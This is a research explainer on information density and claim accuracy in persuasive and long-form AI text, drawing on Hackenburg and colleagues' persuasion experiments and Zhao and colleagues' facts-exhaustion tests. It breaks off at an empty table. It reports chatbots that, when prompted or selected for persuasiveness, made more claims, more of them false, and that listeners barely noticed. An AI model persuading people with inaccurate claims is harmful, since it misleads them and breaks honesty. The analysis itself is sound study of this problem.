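# Do language models run out of true claims when pushed to pack in more facts?

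## What are information density and claim accuracy, and how are they measured?

Large language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general writing, from which it learns many facts. It reliably reproduces facts that appear in thousands of documents, but makes more mistakes with those that appear in only a handful. Researchers studying whether chatbots can change political opinions have found that chatbots are more persuasive when they present more factual claims, but that a smaller share of those claims is accurate.

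In an invented example, a chatbot argues for free bus travel for everyone under 25. In one conversation it offers five facts, and a fact-checker finds one of them false. In another, it is told to use plenty of evidence and offers twenty-five. If five of these are false, the chatbot has made more errors, but its error rate is still 20%. If ten are false, the rate has doubled to 40%. The error rate among the added facts is even higher, at 45%, because nine of the extra twenty are false.

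The average error rate is the number of inaccurate claims divided by the total number of claims, so ten inaccurate claims out of twenty-five give a rate of 40%. The marginal error rate is the number of extra inaccurate claims divided by the number of extra claims when a model is pushed for more facts, so nine out of twenty give a rate of 45%. A high marginal rate shows that the added claims are worse, but not why. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one possible cause, facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its more reliable knowledge first and then falls back on details it is less certain of. A model could in principle stop before that point, but only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in a claim matches the chance that the claim is true.

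### Pushing a model to use more facts

Most of the evidence on persuasion below comes from one large project, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants (about 42,000 separate people, since some took part more than once). A typical participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted two to ten turns.

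The researchers varied the models' behavior in two ways. One was by changing the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it replies. They wrote eight prompts and assigned them at random. In the basic prompt, they asked the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to act as a canvasser who persuades with facts, and to lead with evidence, cite specific studies and "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". The last instruction calls for less familiar facts as well as more of them, and a model might well be less reliable on unfamiliar facts however few it used.

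The other was post-training, which is any training or adaptation after a model's initial, general training that shapes how it behaves. Every commercial chatbot has had some, but Hackenburg and colleagues added their own, aimed at persuasion. The most effective form used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them on predicted persuasiveness without any fact-checking, and the participant saw the reply with the highest score.

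### Counting claims

In this research, a claim is a statement that someone could check against evidence, such as "Bus journeys by under-25s rose by a tenth in the first year." The statement "Free bus travel is only fair" does not count. Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the number of such claims the model makes in one conversation.

The word "density" is slightly misleading here because the definition doesn't divide the number of claims by length. A longer conversation can therefore have a higher density even if each sentence carries no more information. For example, a chatbot that makes one claim in each of ten messages has a density of ten, while one that makes six claims in a single paragraph and then only asks questions has a density of six, even though most readers would call that paragraph denser.

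Extra turns do not account for the large differences between prompts. In the third experiment, models under the information prompt made 21.8 claims per conversation on average, against 4.3 under the basic prompt, and they did so in slightly fewer messages (about 6.4 against 6.9). Deep canvassing, which asks the model to draw out the listener's own views before arguing, produced the most messages per conversation, about 7.7, but only 2.4 claims. That is roughly 3.4 claims per message for the information prompt and 0.3 for deep canvassing. The supplement counts messages and not words, so we can't tell from these figures whether the information prompt put more claims into each sentence or made each message longer.

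A dry, official style could also inflate a software count of claims without adding information. To check for this, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", then repeated their analysis of density with those ratings in place of the claim counts. The results were substantively the same. This supports the link between information and persuasion, but it has no bearing on accuracy, since people can feel that they have learned a lot from false claims.

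### Checking them

Nobody could check several hundred thousand claims by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the work to language models. The procedure had these steps:

1. GPT-4o read each message and listed every checkable claim in it, phrased so that the claim made sense alone, with the country, the date and any named source kept in.
2. A version of GPT-4o that can search the web took each claim in turn, looked for evidence, and gave a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and its sources.
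3. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if its score was above 50.
4. For each conversation they worked out the share of claims that passed. This share is the claim accuracy.

The first step yielded 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, so at least three in ten messages contained none. The extraction prompt also excluded statements that are "very obvious or extremely common knowledge". That makes sense for fact-checking, but it makes the data slightly less suited to testing whether models run out of true claims. If a model does begin with what it has learned best, some of the claims it is most likely to get right are not counted. And because GPT-4o processed each message separately, a statistic that the chatbot repeated two turns later could be counted twice.

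The threshold in the third step is generous and coarse. A claim that scores 55, perhaps because it cites a real study with the wrong percentage, counts as much as one that scores 100, while a claim that scores 50 counts as inaccurate. The researchers therefore also ran their accuracy analyses on the full 0–100 scale. They report substantively identical results, so their main findings do not depend on the threshold.

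To test the software's reliability, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in each of 198 messages and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. They averaged the two checkers' figures and compared them with the software's using a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. Averaging helped steady the human figures. For single pairs of raters, the correlations in the supplement range from 0.67 to 0.93.

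These results are good, but they have limits that matter for dense arguments. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, that model made the fewest claims of the four tested and had the highest claim accuracy. xAI's Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation under the information prompt, three times as many as the August GPT-4o, and the human checkers saw none of its messages. Versions of GPT-4o also wrote the test messages, extracted the claims and scored them, so an error that all the versions share could pass through every stage. The human check would catch some of these errors, but only in messages from the August GPT-4o.

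The choice of messages probably inflated the correlation too. The researchers picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas most real messages score towards the upper end, and two raters agree more easily on the order of widely spread scores than of bunched ones. The correlation also doesn't reveal a constant bias, because r would be the same if the software scored every message ten points too low. That bias would cancel out when one prompt is compared with another, but a bias against obscure claims in particular would not.

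### Atomic facts in long answers

A separate line of research asks how accurate models are when they write long answers with no one to persuade, for instance a short biography. Its measure, factual precision, is claim accuracy under another name. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, set the pattern. They break an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, because whole sentences are too coarse a unit: 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for them mixed supported and unsupported information. The score for one answer is then

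factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

and the score for a model is the average of this figure over all the prompts to which it gives an answer.

Min and colleagues count a claim as "supported" if a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia, backs it up, which is a narrower test than whether the claim is true. Their score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because dates of birth and lists of films come close to meeting these conditions. Political claims meet them far less well. Whether a policy "cut emissions by a fifth" may depend on the baseline year and on whose estimate one accepts, which is one reason to score such claims on a scale, as the persuasion study did. Min and colleagues' score also ignores what an answer leaves out,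 so an answer containing a single supported fact gets full marks.

FActScore checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page, so it can miss evidence that appears elsewhere. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because the director's name appears on the film's page, not on Flaherty's. Two later checkers were designed to fix this. SAFE, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, then runs several Google searches on it. BAFE, from Zhao and colleagues, tries Wikipedia first, runs a single Google search on each fact that fails there, and counts a fact as an error if it fails both checks.

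Zhao and colleagues compared all three on 786 atomic facts from biographies. Three people with unrestricted internet access judged each fact, and the study treated the majority verdict as correct.

| Checker | Evidence it uses | Agreement with human judges | Time per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | 0.67 minutes | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per fact | 84.48% | 28.70 minutes | $0.49 |
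| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search | 89.31% | 7.17 minutes | $0.07 |

BAFE's developers ran this comparison themselves, on one kind of text, and FActScore did worse partly because the facts were judged by a different standard from the one it was first tested on. Min and colleagues had asked their human judges to rely only on Wikipedia, and by that standard their automatic version came within 2% of the judges' overall score for a model. Matching the judges on each fact is harder, because facts wrongly accepted no longer offset facts wrongly rejected.

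The correlation of 0.84 in the persuasion study differs from the table's figures in the same way. It compares averages for whole messages, so it cannot be converted into a rate of wrong verdicts on single claims. Even BAFE disagrees with the human majority on about one fact in nine. In a study meant to detect changes of a few percentage points, this much disagreement is tolerable if the wrong verdicts are spread evenly across short and long answers, but a serious problem if they are not.

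### Averaging over conversations or over claims

Once every claim has a verdict, there are two ways to combine the verdicts into one percentage, and they can give quite different results. For example, suppose the chatbot has three conversations about the bus policy. It makes 4 claims in the first, all accurate; 20 in the second, 10 of them accurate; and none in the third.

Pooling all the claims gives 14 accurate out of 24, or 58%. Scoring each conversation separately gives 100% for the first and 50% for the second, a mean of 75%. The third contains no claims, so it has no score and is left out of the mean. Both figures are correct. The pooled figure is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all 24 is accurate. The mean describes the typical conversation that contains any claims, and it gives each of the 4 claims in the first conversation five times the weight of each of the 20 in the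 second.

When Hackenburg and colleagues compare models and prompts, they average accuracy over conversations and leave out those without claims. FActScore similarly averages over answers and leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer. These omissions matter little for biographies, but in the persuasion data they affect some prompts much more than others. The sample sizes for the third experiment's accuracy figures imply that fewer than 1% of conversations were left out under the information prompt, compared with about 26% under the other seven prompts.

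The accuracy comparison therefore includes nearly all of the information-prompt conversations but only three-quarters of the others, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. The conversations left out may include those on issues where the model has few facts to offer. When a prompt doesn't insist on facts, the model can argue from values and make no checkable claims, but the information prompt requires it to make some, and those count toward its measured accuracy.

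The choice of average also limits what one can calculate from published figures. In the example, the mean density is 8 claims per conversation (24 claims over three conversations, including the empty one) and the mean error rate is 25%. Multiplying them gives 2 false claims per conversation, but the true figure is 3.3 (10 false claims over three conversations). The multiplied figure is too low whenever the conversations with more claims are also less accurate, which is the pattern that facts exhaustion would produce.

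## What happened to accuracy when models were pushed to use more facts?

Accuracy fell in most cases. Across the project, 81% of the models' claims counted as accurate, and the average accuracy score was 77 out of 100. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told some of the newest models to argue with facts, accuracy dropped by between 10 and 16 percentage points. It dropped by about 2 points when they selected a model's replies for persuasiveness, and it was 12.5 points lower in a newer version of GPT-4o than in an older one. However, one kind of training led to slightly more claims and noticeably higher accuracy.

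### More claims and more persuasion

The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's opinions after a conversation with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across all the experiments, the basic prompt shifted opinion by 8.34 points on the 100-point scale and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27% more. The table gives the results for each prompt in the third experiment, which used the newest models: GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

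| Prompt | Instruction in brief | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Argue with facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 points |
| Debate | Use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.16 points |
| Mixed | Choose freely among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 points |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.91 points |
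| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 6.9 | −0.80 points |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | (baseline) |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views first | 2.4 | −3.47 points |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.82 points |

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Pooling all the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. They compared prompts rather than single conversations because they had assigned the prompts at random. In single conversations, an interested participant might both draw out more claims and be easier to persuade, which would link claims to persuasion even if the claims had no effect.

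Even with random assignment, the 0.30 points isn't the effect of adding one claim to an otherwise identical argument, because the prompts differ in more than the number of claims. The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. In the first round of conversations, which used many smaller models, the debate prompt produced fewer claims than the information prompt (5.7 compared with 8.9) but was slightly more persuasive (1.97 points above the basic prompt, compared with 1.41). That difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that the content of claims matters as well as their number.

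The researchers also asked how much of the difference in persuasion among their conditions density could account for. Each condition was a combination of experiment, model, training, prompt and personalization. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, then checked how well that prediction tracked the shifts in opinion, compared with a statistical model that could use every feature of the condition. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in opinion shifts that the conditions produced, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. This too is an association, but it means that anyone who tries to make one of these chatbots more persuasive is likely to end up with one that makes more claims.

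### The information prompt

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest drop in accuracy under the information prompt. It made more than 25 claims per conversation under that prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Its claim accuracy was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

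Each comparison is within a single model, which was assigned its instructions at random, so differences in what the models had learned can't explain the drops in accuracy. However, the comparisons set the information prompt, which produced very dense arguments, against the other seven prompts combined. Those include the debate, mixed and norms prompts, which produced about 12 claims each, as well as much sparser ones. If accuracy declines steadily as claims are added, a comparison with only the sparsest prompts would show a larger drop.

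The third experiment also included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell significantly less under the information prompt than that of the March version or GPT-4.5. The prompt also added fewer claims to its conversations and increased its persuasiveness less. Accuracy therefore fell more in the two models that added more claims. That's what one would expect if adding claims lowered accuracy, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, especially as their training differs.

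GPT-4.5's results also show that the absolute percentages are not very reliable. The second and third experiments drew on the same pool of issues and took place only weeks apart, yet the model's accuracy under the information prompt was 56% in the second and 72% in the third. That 72% is higher than the 70% it scored under the other prompts in the second experiment, so something other than density must have affected the scores. The drops under the information prompt were more consistent, at 14 and 10 points, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments.

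### Selecting or imitating persuasive replies

The reward model provides a different kind of evidence because it changes only which draft the participant sees. The instructions and the model that writes the drafts stay the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations until it produces similar ones. They used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment as examples. They could fine-tune only open models, whose inner workings are available to outsiders, so they used a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows the change each method made, with an asterisk marking changes too large to explain by chance.

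| Method | Models | Persuasion | Claims per conversation | Claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama 3.1, second experiment | +2.32 points* | +1.15* | −2.22 points* |
| Reward model | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, second experiment | −0.08 points | +0.11 | −1.20 points |
| Reward model | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, third experiment | +0.80 points* | +0.32 | −0.30 points |
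| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, second experiment | +0.26 points | +0.42* | +4.89 points* |

With Llama, the replies selected by the reward model were more persuasive, but they were less accurate and contained more claims. The increase was 1.15 claims per conversation, or roughly a quarter, since conversations in the second experiment averaged about five claims across the eight prompts. The instructions were the same with and without selection, so a demand for new or unfamiliar facts can't explain the drop in accuracy. Llama was already writing some drafts with more claims and more errors, and the reward model picked those drafts more often.

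The extra claims can't fully explain the gain in persuasion, though. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must have favored other qualities too, and some of those may be associated with lower accuracy regardless of the number of claims. For example, a precise figure may sound more convincing than a vague statement, but it is also easier to get wrong.

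Selection had much less effect on the commercial models, and both the number of claims and accuracy hardly changed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from. The result fits the idea that accuracy falls when density rises, but it is weak evidence because both changed so little.

Fine-tuning was the exception. It added 0.42 claims per conversation and raised accuracy by 4.89 points, while its effect on persuasion was too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy may have risen because more than half the persuasive conversations in the first experiment came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than most models. Llama may have learned to imitate that accuracy along with the persuasive style. The increase in claims was also small, so a larger gain from better examples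 could have hidden any loss of accuracy from the additional claims.

The number of claims alone is unlikely to determine accuracy, because the change in accuracy per extra claim varied widely. The reward model lowered Llama's accuracy by nearly 2 points for each extra claim. The information prompt gave the March GPT-4o at least 15 more claims and lowered its accuracy by 16 points, which is about 1 point per claim at most. Fine-tuning gave Llama more claims and better accuracy. These figures come from different models, so they don't rule out a common cause.

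### Larger models and newer versions

A model that has learned more facts should be able to make more claims before it runs short of reliable ones. Part of the project allows a rough check of this. The researchers trained open models of very different sizes for conversation on the same 100,000 general dialogues. The larger models were reliably more accurate. They were also more persuasive, by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. So a model that learns more from its initial training can become both more persuasive and more accurate.

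The pattern did not hold among the commercial models, whose developers had each applied their own post-training. GPT-4.5 is thought to be much larger than GPT-3.5 and came out more than two years later, but its share of inaccurate claims in the second experiment was about 13 percentage points higher. At more than 30%, it was about the same as for the small version of Llama 3.1. It seems very unlikely that GPT-4.5 had learned fewer facts than these models. The more likely explanation is how it used them. A model that has learned many facts can score worse than one that has learned fewer if it offers precise details it has only partly learned while the other makes safe, general statements.

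The two versions of GPT-4o make a closer comparison because they are thought to have had about the same amount of initial training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's newer post-training, whose details outsiders can't see.

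The March version also made far more claims when told to use facts, but the information prompt can't explain the whole gap in accuracy. Only about one conversation in eight had that prompt, so the March version's overall accuracy must have been close to the 78% it achieved with the other prompts. That puts the August version's in the high 80s, so the March version was less accurate even in conversations where it averaged fewer than ten claims. Either its accuracy starts to fall at quite low densities, or the new post-training made its claims less reliable for some other reason. Because OpenAI changed everything at once, this comparison can't show which.

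### The most persuasive combinations

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone used every available method together. They trained a statistical model to predict the shift in opinion from the features of each condition, and used it to select the 500 conversations with the largest predicted shifts. To keep the test fair, they made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation.

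These conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, the shift was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30.0% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The researchers had selected these conversations for predicted persuasiveness, so the fourfold increase in claims and the near doubling of the error rate were side effects of that selection. Unlike the tests of the information prompt, this comparison mixes different models. The March GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were the most persuasive models in the study and were most persuasive under the information prompt, so they probably account for many of the 500 conversations. Both were less accurate than the August GPT-4o. Some of the gap between 30.0% and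 16.0% therefore reflects which models were used rather than how many claims they made.

### Newer models in 2026

All of these results come from models available by May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones between October 2025 and May 2026, comparing chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political opinions, every model used the information strategy that had worked best in the earlier project.

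The models made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with 21.8 under the information prompt in the earlier project's third experiment. Conversations lasted around six and a half exchanges in both. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different sets of issues, but it suggests that recent models give even more facts when asked for them than earlier models did.

Human persuaders made far fewer claims than the AI. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation. That was an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. They still typed only 59 words per message, while the AI averaged 294.

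In one experiment, some participants talked to a version of the AI that had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and reply as slowly. It made about 12 claims per conversation, a third as many as the unrestricted version, and lost its lead over the coached debaters. Because its messages were so much shorter, it still made more claims per 100 words, roughly 3.4 compared with 1.9. The restricted version should be more accurate if a model runs out of reliable facts as claims accumulate over a conversation, but less accurate if errors come from cramming many claims into few words.

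Comparing accuracy between these two conditions would be close to a direct test, because the models, instructions and issues were the same. In the article, the researchers use the conditions to explain persuasion, not accuracy. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because a model with only 51 words to spare may leave out the dates, sources and exact percentages that are easiest to get wrong.

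Hackenburg and colleagues report that accuracy "varied widely" in the 2026 experiments. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The models averaged 37 claims per conversation while people made only a handful, which suggests that a model can make many more claims than a person without being less accurate. But this doesn't show that those models stayed as accurate when they added claims. For example, a model's accuracy could fall from 95% to 85% when it was told to use more facts and still be higher than a person's.

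The 2026 experiments also help to explain why methods that increase persuasion don't screen out false claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants could barely tell them apart, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). In the earlier project, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. If listeners respond about equally to true and false claims, then selecting for persuasiveness does nothing to stop a model from adding claims when it runs short of reliable facts.

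The most recent model to receive the same information prompt is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave it the original wording in July 2026 to test whether warnings reduce a chatbot's influence. The model talked to 1,500 British adults about 60 policies, chosen because the earlier project had found relatively strong persuasion on them. Without a warning, opinions moved by 12.6 points over the conversation, and a label identifying the chatbot as AI made practically no difference. When participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and saw those instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

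The chatbot in this experiment still used facts to persuade people effectively, but the article's results cover people's reactions to it, not the number or accuracy of its claims. Every participant also talked to a chatbot with the information prompt, so there was no style with fewer facts to compare it with. Participants rated their agreement with "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" at only 1.85 out of 7 on average, but this is no evidence that the facts were correct, because people in the other 2026 experiments were poor at recognizing false claims.

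There is therefore firm evidence only for models from 2024 and early 2025 that the same model is less accurate with the information prompt than with a mixture of prompts. The 2026 articles show that newer models make more claims under similar instructions and that some are much more accurate than others. Showing that the drop in accuracy has shrunk or disappeared would require repeating the earlier comparison with a newer model, having it argue the same issues under dense and sparse prompts, and checking every claim.

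## Do models run out of reliable facts as they write more?

Research on long factual answers comes closer to explaining why accuracy falls, because researchers can vary an answer's length while keeping its subject the same. In the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they got longer. They concluded that the main cause was facts exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of reliable facts. Their data partly support this. GPT-4o seems to put its most reliable facts first, but it uses them up within a few sentences. After that, its error rate hardly changes unless the instructions keep it to a narrow topic.

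### Earlier findings on position and length

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that all three systems they tested, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, were less accurate near the end of a biography than near the start. They suggested this happens because facts that come early, such as a person's nationality and profession, appear more often in the text that models learn from, and because early mistakes can lead to later ones. For example, a model that wrongly calls an actor a director may go on to list films he never directed.

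Their data contain some evidence of this second process. The people who checked the biographies marked a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported fact or had nothing to do with the person. Irrelevant facts made up about 14% of all facts for InstructGPT and 8% for ChatGPT. Few of these were simply off the subject, so a noticeable share of the text from these early models followed from an earlier error.

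PerplexityAI's results don't fit facts exhaustion so well. It combines a language model with a search engine, so it has less need to fall back on half-learned details, yet its accuracy also fell toward the end. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) also found that models given retrieved text were more accurate overall, but still less accurate in later sentences than in early ones. However, search doesn't fully make up for missing knowledge, since PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was writing about.

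Tu and colleagues also asked whether models know less about the facts they mention later in a text. They took the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, turned each atomic fact into a question with an answer, and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was true. This gave them two scores, Self-Known (the share of supported facts that the model judges correct) and Self-Unknown (the share of unsupported facts that it judges incorrect).

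When "None of the above" was added as an option, ChatGPT rejected many supported facts that it had accepted before, especially facts from later in the biography. So ChatGPT was less confident in later facts even when they were true, as one would expect if it had started with the facts it had learned best. However, a question based on a later sentence can also be vaguer, because it may refer to a film or a job that only an earlier sentence names, and "None of the above" is a reasonable answer to a vague question.

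The results for newer models were mixed. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models were generally most accurate at the start. But in Gemini, Claude and the Mistral models, Self-Known and Self-Unknown barely changed from start to end. Self-Known should have fallen if the models were moving to less reliable knowledge. In the two Mistral models, accuracy hardly fell either. The number of unsupported claims rose because the later parts of their text contained more claims, while the share that were unsupported stayed almost the same.

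Tu and colleagues derived a formula that connects the two scores to accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − Self-Unknown) ÷ (2 − Self-Unknown − Self-Known)

The formula assumes that a model accepts exactly as many claims as are true. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. The model accepts 72 of them (a Self-Known score of 90%), rejects 12 of the 20 false ones (a Self-Unknown score of 60%) and accepts the other 8. That makes 80 accepted claims, and the formula gives 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. For ChatGPT, the estimates closely matched the human checks at each position. But the formula gives the same accuracy whenever both scores are the same, so it can't explain a fall in accuracy if neither score changes.

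The evidence above concerns position within an answer. Early studies seemed to disagree about a separate question, whether longer answers are less accurate as a whole. Wei and colleagues, who developed the SAFE checker, saw accuracy decline in longer outputs. Zhao and colleagues cite *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) as finding that longer descriptions don't contain more invented material.

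The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues also found that errors cluster late. They studied descriptions of pictures, where the picture gives the model everything it needs and the model doesn't have to recall facts. In the six models they tested, between 23% and 44% of the objects named in the later part of a description were not in the picture. The clustering also appeared in short descriptions, so they concluded that writing less doesn't remove it, which is a weaker claim than saying that length does no harm.

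### Longer biographies from GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer responses are less accurate by changing only the requested length. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and checked each atomic fact with BAFE, their automatic checker. Accuracy was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. They also asked for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. Accuracy on these was higher and fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

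They tested three explanations on biographies. Early mistakes might lead to later ones, which they call error propagation. The model might write less accurately when it has more preceding text to take into account, which they call long context. Or the model might run out of reliable facts, which they call facts exhaustion.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

To test error propagation, the researchers turned each biography into a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every unsupported fact. They then calculated how closely each value was related to the value *k* places later:

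r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for the fact at position *t*, and x̄ is the biography's error rate. Because each x_t is either 0 or 1, r_k is roughly the chance of an error *k* places after another error, minus the chance of one *k* places after a supported fact. For GPT-4o, r_1 was about 0.1, so a fact right after an error was about 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong than one right after a supported fact. For facts two to eight places apart, r_k was close to zero.

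The pattern was similar in GPT-3.5 and somewhat stronger in a small version of Llama 3.1, where the figure for neighboring facts was 0.18. Some of this may not be propagation, because neighboring facts often come from the same sentence, where a single wrong date can produce two wrong atomic facts.

However, correlation is a poor way to detect a small, lasting effect. If each error made every later fact one percentage point more likely to be wrong, r_k would be only about 0.01 at every distance. But after five errors in a biography, the remaining facts would be five points less accurate, more than the entire drop that Zhao and colleagues observed.

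In a more direct test, they replaced some details in the first sentence of each biography with false ones and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Accuracy after the original first sentence | Accuracy after the altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
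| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. In one biography, the researchers changed the radio host Mike Trivisonno's city from Cleveland to Cincinnati, and in the next sentence GPT-4o placed his show on a Cleveland station. The altered versions were slightly more accurate, perhaps because they were less detailed, averaging 58.6 facts after the first sentence compared with 60.4 in the originals. The continuation of Trivisonno's altered biography left out his date of birth, which GPT-4o had got wrong in the original.

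This was a mild test because most of the details in the altered sentences were still true, and a wrong date of birth affects little else in a life story.

### Does a longer text make the model less accurate?

To test the long-context explanation, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and varied only the length of the first. They measured accuracy only in the second section, which was always about 200 words on the person's career.

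Accuracy in the career section barely changed when more text came before it. When the first section covered early life, accuracy was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When it covered personal life, accuracy was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450.

This experiment also gives the better evidence on error propagation. A first section that is 300 words longer contains several more errors of different kinds, made by GPT-4o itself. If errors had a lasting effect on later text, the career section should have become clearly less accurate, but it didn't.

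These texts were much shorter than those in the 2026 persuasion experiments, though, where the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. A model that does well with 450 words of preceding text could still do worse with four times as much.

### One topic or two

If a model runs out of reliable facts, it should do so sooner on a narrow topic than on a broad one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write about two parts of a person's life, such as their early life and their career, in two ways. In the single-topic version, it wrote a separate 400-word answer on each part. In the two-topic version, it wrote two answers that each covered both parts in about 200 words apiece, with the order switched in the second answer. Both versions therefore produced about 800 words, divided equally between the two topics.

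The two-topic version was more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, accuracy was 88.27% in the two-topic version and 86.02% in the single-topic one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% versus 82.49%.

The experiment in effect compares 200-word and 400-word sections on the same topics, which allows a rough estimate of the error rate in the added text. If the first half of a 400-word section is as accurate as a 200-word section, and both halves contain the same number of facts, the error rate for early life and career would be about 12% in the first 200 words and 16% in the next 200. For early life and personal life, it would be about 15% and 20%. In both cases, the error rate in the second half is nearly 40% higher than in the first.

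This result is the strongest evidence for facts exhaustion. Neither error propagation nor long context explains it well, because the answers in both versions were about 400 words long. The versions differed in how much GPT-4o had to write about each topic.

A comparison with the ordinary biographies supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate in 500-word biographies, where it could choose what to write about, but only 85% to 88% accurate when it had to divide 400 words between two set topics.

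### Where accuracy falls

The same kind of arithmetic gives a less expected result for the ordinary biographies. If the number of facts per word is constant, we can calculate the accuracy of each additional stretch of text from the averages that Zhao and colleagues report. For example, if accuracy is 94.5% in the first 100 words and 92.2% over all 200, it must be 89.9% in the second 100.

| Part of the biography | Implied accuracy | Implied error rate |
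|---|---|---|
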